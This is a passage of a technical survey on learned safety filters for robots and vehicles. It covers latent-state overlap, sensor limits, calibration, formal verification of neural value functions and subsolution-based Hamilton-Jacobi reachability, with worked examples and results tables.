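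In a hardware experiment, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table, and a single network adapted to forbidden regions that the user chose with a picture. In a test with 15 replayed sweeps per setting, stricter calibration kept the chocolates farther from the forbidden region.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

All these corrections take the latent state as input. If the encoder maps a safe situation and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the filter must either accept both or reject both. Changing the threshold or retraining the value function can't separate them, because the value function receives the same input in both cases.

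Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how often this happens. Camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state twice, so they sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, which are transitions that lead to a failure even if the robot then brakes. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard:

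$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid accepting any recorded hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one. It then also refuses the safe transitions in those cells, so its share of false failures is at least $D_0$. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The test was a simulation. A planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders. One was the planner's own, trained without safety labels. The next was the same encoder with safety labels added to its training. The last was a small separate encoder trained only on the labels. For each one they trained a classifier and set its threshold by conformal prediction to accept at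 most 2% of hazards on average:

| Encoder | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's, with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% limit to within sampling error, but the filters on the first two encoders refused about twice as many safe actions as the third and accepted far more of the hazards that the block caused. The calibration limits the average error rate over all hazards, and most hazards involved walls, which a filter can avoid without detecting the block.

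The overlap does not measure how often a real filter would refuse. It depends on how fine the cells are, because a single hazard marks a whole cell. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner's encoder and to 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same push but the block in different places, so that the push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner's encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states. The filter using this encoder rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. Each of those 116 pairs contains a false success that a higher threshold could remove only by also rejecting the safe push.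 The filter using the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

The better encoder, which was separate from the planner's, also made the filter more useful when it ran with the planner. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The filter on the planner's encoder cut collisions to 4% of runs, but the ball reached only 39% of reachable goals. With the filter on the separate encoder, the ball collided in 7% of runs and still reached 72% of reachable goals.

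Small prediction errors don't rule out this problem. If an encoder drops the block, the dynamics model doesn't have to predict it, and the predicted and inferred states can match exactly just before a collision. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proves that no monitor reading the latent state can detect a discarded safety-relevant quantity if that quantity is unstable, can become arbitrarily dangerous and leaves no trace in what the encoder keeps. If the discarded quantity decays by itself, a safety margin can allow for it. In an experiment with 60 encoders for a cart on a track, the latent prediction error did not indicate which encoders could support a useful safety bound.

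### When the camera itself misses the hazard

A separate encoder can recover the block because it is visible in the image, but not information the camera didn't record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested two cases of such missing information on a real Franka arm.

In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, the arm failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because the colour-only filter often took over before the wax overheated. Its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate because it had not learned that lifting prevents overheating.

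Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that took only colour images as input but learned to reconstruct infrared images as well. With this extra training data, its fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter still couldn't estimate the temperature reliably, so it took over earlier than the infrared version and at more variable temperatures.

In the other case, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. Without calibration, the colour-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A world model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

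Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills to calibrate both filters to a miss rate of 12%. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Sensors | Full bottle: robot poured and spilled | Empty bottle: robot completed the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the target false-success rate. But the colour-only filter allowed the pouring motion almost as rarely with an empty bottle as with a full one, so it kept false successes low mostly by blocking the motion.

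## Proving a neural value function safe for every state in a region

Calibration on sampled outcomes always leaves room for a small share of accepted states to fail. If the network is small and the machine has few state variables, a computer can sometimes prove that none of them does. The proof needs no long simulated runs, because two conditions on a single step are enough. Every accepted state must lie outside the failure set, and from every accepted state some action must lead to another accepted state:

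$$V(s)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ h(s)\ge0,\qquad\qquad V(s)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\ge0$$

A machine that starts in the accepted set and always takes such an action never leaves the set, so it never fails. The function doesn't have to equal the true value anywhere, because only its sign matters.

Finding a suitable action for every state makes verification harder. Researchers therefore often fix a policy $\pi$ and check that its action leads to an accepted state, $V(f_\pi(s))\ge0$. The proof then covers the policy that the machine will run.

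Because the conditions apply to every state, they also reveal constant errors, which ACoFi can miss. If a network overestimates the safety margin by 2 metres everywhere, a proof attempt fails because the network classifies a car 1 metre past the front of the wall as safe.

### Bounding a network box by box

Suppose a robot stands on a beam that ends 3 metres to either side of its centre. Its position is $x$, so $h(x)=3-|x|$. In each step, the policy halves the robot's distance from the centre and a steady wind pushes the robot 1 metre to the right. The next position is $x'=x/2+1$. The value network has two neurons:

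$$V(x)=2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{0,z\}$$

The network accepts positions up to 2.5 metres from the centre, all of which lie on the beam. The proof must still show that $V(x')\ge0$ for every accepted $x$ between −4 and 4.

A verifier can do this by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. On the whole region, $x'$ lies between −1 and 3, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x')$ is at most 3 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x')$ is at most 1. $V(x')$ is therefore at least $2.5-3-1=-1.5$. This bound is too loose to prove anything, partly because the two neurons can't reach their maxima at the same position. The verifier halves the box and tries again:

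| Box for $x$ | Range of $V(x)$ | Range of $x'$ | Bounds on $V(x')$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | proved |
| 0 to 4 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | −0.5 to 1.5 | split again |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |
| 2 to 4 | −1.5 to 0.5 | 2 to 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | split again |
| 2 to 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | proved |
| 3 to 4 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 2.5 to 3 | −0.5 to 0 | no accepted states |

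The boxes that needed no further splitting cover the whole region, which completes the proof.

A bound can be inconclusive even when the network is right, so the verifier also tests individual points. If training had left the network's output 1.2 metres too high, the midpoint of the last box, 3.5, would have a value of +0.2 even though it lies beyond the end of the beam. The verifier would return this position as a counterexample.

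Some counterexamples are safe states rather than false successes. If an engineer raised the threshold for the original network from 0 to 1, the accepted set would end 1.5 metres from the centre. From 1.2 metres the robot would move to 1.6, outside the set, so the proof would fail. But the robot would still be safe, because from there it never gets further than 2 metres from the centre.

Practical verifiers use tighter bounds. For a box of inputs, they can bound the network's output above and below by explicit functions of the input. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses this result for filters with perception networks. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, dividing each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million boxes.

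Some verifiers split on the neurons instead. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and once the verifier fixes this for all of them, the network is a linear function. On the beam, if $x'\ge0$, then $V(x')=1.5-x/2$, which is negative only for $x>3$, where the network accepts no states. If $x'<0$, then $V(x')=3.5+x/2$, which is negative only for $x<-7$, outside the region. Mixed-integer linear programming automates this search. A network with $N$ neurons has up to $2^N$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but bounds on the neurons' inputs rule out many of them.

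### Training until the proof succeeds

Few networks pass such a test straight after ordinary training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used the counterexamples to repair them:

1. Train a value network for a fixed policy with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues.
2. Search for counterexamples by following gradients from many random accepted states, and train the network on those found.
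3. When the search stops finding any, run the mixed-integer verifier on the whole region.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves both conditions, stop.

The training lowers the learned value of an accepted state in the failure set. If a state's successor is not accepted, the training lowers the state's value relative to the successor's.

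Repair of this kind tends to shrink the accepted set, sometimes to nothing. Yang and colleagues counteract this by looking for rejected states that are outside the failure set and can reach the accepted set in one step. Adding such a state to a valid accepted set keeps the set valid, so training raises the values of these states. For a robot arm, this increased the accepted share of safe states from zero to 40%.

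Verification was also faster because the initial training penalised the network when two neighbouring states activated different neurons, which left fewer linear pieces to check. For a unicycle with three state variables, the time for the final proof fell from 43 minutes to 12 seconds.

The value networks had two layers of 32 neurons. Yang and colleagues obtained a proof for all nine of their test systems on an eight-core processor. The repair times below include failed verification attempts but not the initial training:

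| System | State variables | Repair time | Final proof | Verification attempts | Share of safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 1 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 1 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 1 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 1 | 91% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 1 | 40% |
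| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 4 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 2 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 15 | 40% |

Verifying the robot arm's network took 15 attempts. In the first 14, the gradient search found no counterexamples even though some remained, so relying on the search alone would have meant accepting an invalid network.

Proof time depends on the dynamics as well as the number of state variables. The arm has more state variables than the cart, but its motion is linear in this model, so the verifier doesn't need a second network for the dynamics.

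Yang and colleagues calculated the last column by drawing random states, running the policy for 100 steps from each, and measuring the share of successful starting states that the network accepted. They don't report how many accepted states failed before the repair, so the reduction in false successes is unknown. In one example with the robot dog, an earlier unverified network accepted a starting state that led to a collision, and the repaired network rejected it.

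Better counterexamples can speed up the repair. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to map whole regions of counterexamples, then draws training states from those regions. On four of Yang and colleagues' systems and a new race-car system, this led to faster proofs and generally larger accepted sets. The trees only estimate where the errors are, so the final check is still a proof by mixed-integer programming.

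### From training error to value error

Another kind of proof bounds how far the learned value can be from the true one. DeepReach reduces the residual, the difference between the two sides of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, but only at sampled states. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the residual over a whole region and use it to bound the value error.

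Suppose the learned value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the end of the time horizon $T$, and the residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ at every state and time. Then

$$|\tilde V(s,t)-V^*(s,t)|\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2(T-t)$$

The residual is an error in how fast the value changes, so it can add up over the remaining time. If the residual for the car is at most 0.5 metres per second and 4 seconds remain, the learned value is at most 2 metres too high, apart from $\varepsilon_1$. Raising the threshold by the full error bound removes every state from which even the best policy would fail, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy derived from the network succeeds from the remaining states.

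Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove the residual limit. It searches for a state and time at which the residual is too large. Because the solver works to a numerical tolerance, a counterexample may be spurious, but a result that none exists proves the limit holds. If the solver returns a counterexample, training continues near it, as in the repair loop of Yang and colleagues.

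The demonstration used a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control input. The task was to find which positions and speeds the point could reach from a given starting set within 1 second. The network had a single layer of 16 neurons. Proving a total error limit of 0.3 took 23 minutes. For a limit of 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After three more minutes of training, the proof succeeded in 46 minutes. Proving a limit of 0.243 for the same network took another 92 minutes, but more training could not bring the error down to the next target of about 0.219.

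This bound is loose for such a small problem. The formula that defines the starting set gives a margin of −0.5 at the set's centre and 0 at its edge, so an error of 0.243 is almost half that range. Larger networks would probably fit better, but dReal would then have to check longer formulas. Solanki and colleagues note that their theorem also works with a residual limit estimated from samples. In that case, the bound is also an estimate.

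### Functions that err only on the cautious side

A bound on the error in both directions is more than a safety filter needs, because false successes come only from values that are too high. Let $W(s,\tau)$ be a function of the state and the remaining time $\tau$. It can't produce false successes if it meets two conditions:

$$W(s,\tau)\le h(s),\qquad\qquad H(s,\nabla W)-\partial_\tau W\ge0\ \text{ wherever } W\ge0$$

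Here $H$ is the fastest rate at which any action can raise $W$ through the machine's motion. Such a function is a subsolution, and it errs only on the cautious side. If the machine starts in a state with $W\ge0$ and always takes the action that raises $W$ fastest, $W$ changes at the rate $H-\partial_\tau W$. This rate is never negative, so $W$ never drops below its starting value. Since the margin $h$ is at least as large as $W$, it never becomes negative either, and the machine doesn't fail.

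Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. Take $W=d-v^2/10$. Under full braking, $d$ falls at rate $v$ and $v^2/10$ falls at $1.6v$, so $W$ rises at $0.6v$ and the inequality holds. With this function, a car travelling at 20 metres per second counts as safe only if it is at least 40 metres from the wall, although 25 would be enough. If $W=d-v^2/20$ instead, the second term falls at only $0.8v$, so $W$ falls at $0.2v$ and violates the inequality. At the same speed, this function counts the car as safe 20 metres from the wall, which is too close for it to stop in time.

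If the inequality fails slightly, the error in $W$ is limited. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the left-hand side of the inequality never falls below $-c$, then $W$ is at most $c\tau$ too high, so raising the threshold to $cT$ is enough. This is a one-sided version of Solanki and colleagues' bound. It also requires the limit $c$ to hold everywhere, and *ConDR* acknowledges that a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of $c$.

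*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) trains a network towards a subsolution. The network takes the positions and sizes of nearby obstacles as input, so it can be used in new scenes without retraining. Its last layer subtracts a positive amount from a smoothed version of the margin, which guarantees $W\le h$ up to smoothing error. The network's structure does not guarantee the inequality. Training penalises violations of it at sampled states while pushing $W$ up to enlarge the accepted set. A search for the worst violations supplies more training examples.

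On 2 million new configurations, the trained network violated the inequality in 0.08% of cases, compared with 0.22% without the search. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to this network, and Jang and Xiao don't claim formal soundness.

They also give a reason to avoid DeepReach's usual training target. For problems without disturbances, they prove that a function can satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation almost everywhere, except at kinks where its slope jumps, and still be wrong, but only by being too high. In their tests, training on the equation alone missed 0.7% of the safe set, compared with 0.9% for the new method, but it produced false successes, and the car collided in up to 0.14% of runs.

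### Does the trained function err on the cautious side in practice?

Jang and Xiao first tested their network on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute a grid solution. In nine settings with up to six obstacles near the car, the network had no false successes with respect to the best policy, apart from errors within the grid's tolerance of 0.02. The car never collided when it followed the network's own policy. The network accepted between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe set. Each of the six competing methods had false successes or collisions in at least one setting.

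*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) presents a competing method, but "certified" in its title means a sampling guarantee with a violation rate and a confidence level, not a proof for every state. In Jang and Xiao's comparison, the method accepted between 59% and 95% of the safe set and still had false successes in two of the nine settings.

In three more crowded settings, Jang and Xiao's network had to merge obstacles into larger ones, and the share of the safe set it covered fell to 86–94%. In one scene, 784 grid points were false successes, about one in 100,000. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, and a simple check of the input range would have flagged them.

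Jang and Xiao then calibrated every method with Lin and Bansal's threshold, using the original sample size and guarantee. Jang and Xiao's network needed no correction in eight of the 12 settings. In scenes with dead ends, it accepted 96.6% of the safe set after calibration. OCR, a competing method that learns from grid solutions, dropped from 99.2% to 79.7%, although the two figures come from partly different scenes.

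The calibration makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't certify the network for new scenes. It used at most four scenes from each setting, and its guarantee covers only states in those scenes. A new arrangement of obstacles would require a new calibration, which the method is designed to avoid.

### A correct accepted set with an unsafe policy

The other test involved a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spherical obstacles. Solving the problem on a grid was infeasible, so Jang and Xiao built a reference set by trying 1,027 fixed control sequences from each sampled state. If any sequence avoided every obstacle for 1 second, they counted the state as safe. The true safe set may be larger, because an untried sequence might work where all 1,027 failed.

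They compared their network with DeepReach, which they trained separately for each scene:

| Setting | Reference set accepted, DeepReach | Collisions, DeepReach | Reference set accepted, Jang and Xiao | Collisions, Jang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few spheres | 100% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.004% |
| Many spheres | 99.7% | 0.29% | 79.3% | 0.16% |
| Large room | 99.8% | 13.2% | 96.4% | 0.025% |

In the large room, only 0.7% of the states that DeepReach accepted were outside the reference set, so almost all of them were safe under the best possible policy. But when the quadrotor followed DeepReach's own policy from accepted states, it collided in 13% of runs. At least 12% of the accepted states were therefore false successes from which a better policy could have avoided a collision.

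This can happen because the filter uses the sign of the value and the policy uses its slope. A function that was +1 at every safe state and −1 everywhere else would define exactly the right accepted set, but its slope would be zero almost everywhere, giving the controller no direction to steer. The subsolution inequality also constrains the slope, so its guarantee also covers the policy derived from $W$.

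The large room was a hard test for DeepReach, which had the same training budget there as in rooms about a ninth of the size. But longer training doesn't necessarily close the gap. For the simulated car, DeepReach had no false successes against the grid solution after either 10 or 48 minutes of training per scene, yet its policy collided in up to 0.2% of runs after 10 minutes of training and up to 0.7% after 48.

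Lin and Bansal's calibration detects the problem because it runs the policy. In the large room, it cut the share of all states accepted for DeepReach to 4%, compared with 78% for Jang and Xiao's network. That network still had collisions in every setting, so either its inequality failed somewhere or the simulation's time steps introduced errors. When Jang and Xiao trained it to a stricter limit on violations, collisions became 2.5 to 15 times rarer.

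### When the machine differs from the model

Even a proof that covers every state applies to a mathematical model of the machine. Yang and colleagues' verifier requires piecewise linear functions, so for seven of their nine systems they replaced the equations of motion, the failure margin or both with fitted networks. The proofs for these seven systems hold for the fitted networks, and Yang and colleagues leave the fitting error to future work.

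The proof for the beam assumed that the wind pushes the robot 1 metre per step. If the real push is 1.6 metres, a robot that starts at 2.5 metres moves to 2.85 and then to 3.025, past the end of the beam. The proof is still correct for the model, but the accepted starting position is a false success on the real beam.

An engineer can allow for a model error of known maximum size by proving a stronger bound on the next state's value. From any accepted position on the beam, the next position has a value of at least 0.25. Since $V$ changes by at most 1 per metre, the accepted set remains valid for any push between 0.75 and 1.25 metres. In general, if the model's next state is wrong by at most $e$, and $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it is enough to prove $V(f_\pi(s))\ge Le$ for every accepted state $s$.

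In the theorem for their safety filter, Clement and colleagues explicitly assume that the fitted model of the car under its backup policy matches the true motion at every accepted state. They also drove a real race car with this filter on a circuit new to the filter and recorded no safety violations. A fitted network is unlikely to match a real car exactly, so that result is evidence only about those drives.

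Givens and colleagues build an allowance for model error into training. Their method, ConDR, aims for $H-\partial_\tau W\ge\varepsilon$ instead of $H-\partial_\tau W\ge 0$. If this holds everywhere and the model's value of $H$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then $W$ is still a subsolution for the real machine. In tests on four simulated systems with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR had the lowest rates of false successes and collisions, but slightly more interventions than DeepReach and a version of DeepReach trained with adversarial simulations.

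For example, suppose the model assumes that the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but the real car brakes at only 4.5. Let $W=d-v^2/9$. During braking in the model, $W$ rises at a rate of $v/9$, or 2.2 metres per second when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The real car's weaker brakes reduce this rate by $v/9$, so $W$ stays constant. At that speed, the filter requires 44.4 metres to stop, which is the distance the real car needs. Choosing $\varepsilon$ requires knowing the largest mismatch in the region, but tests on the real car can only estimate it from samples.
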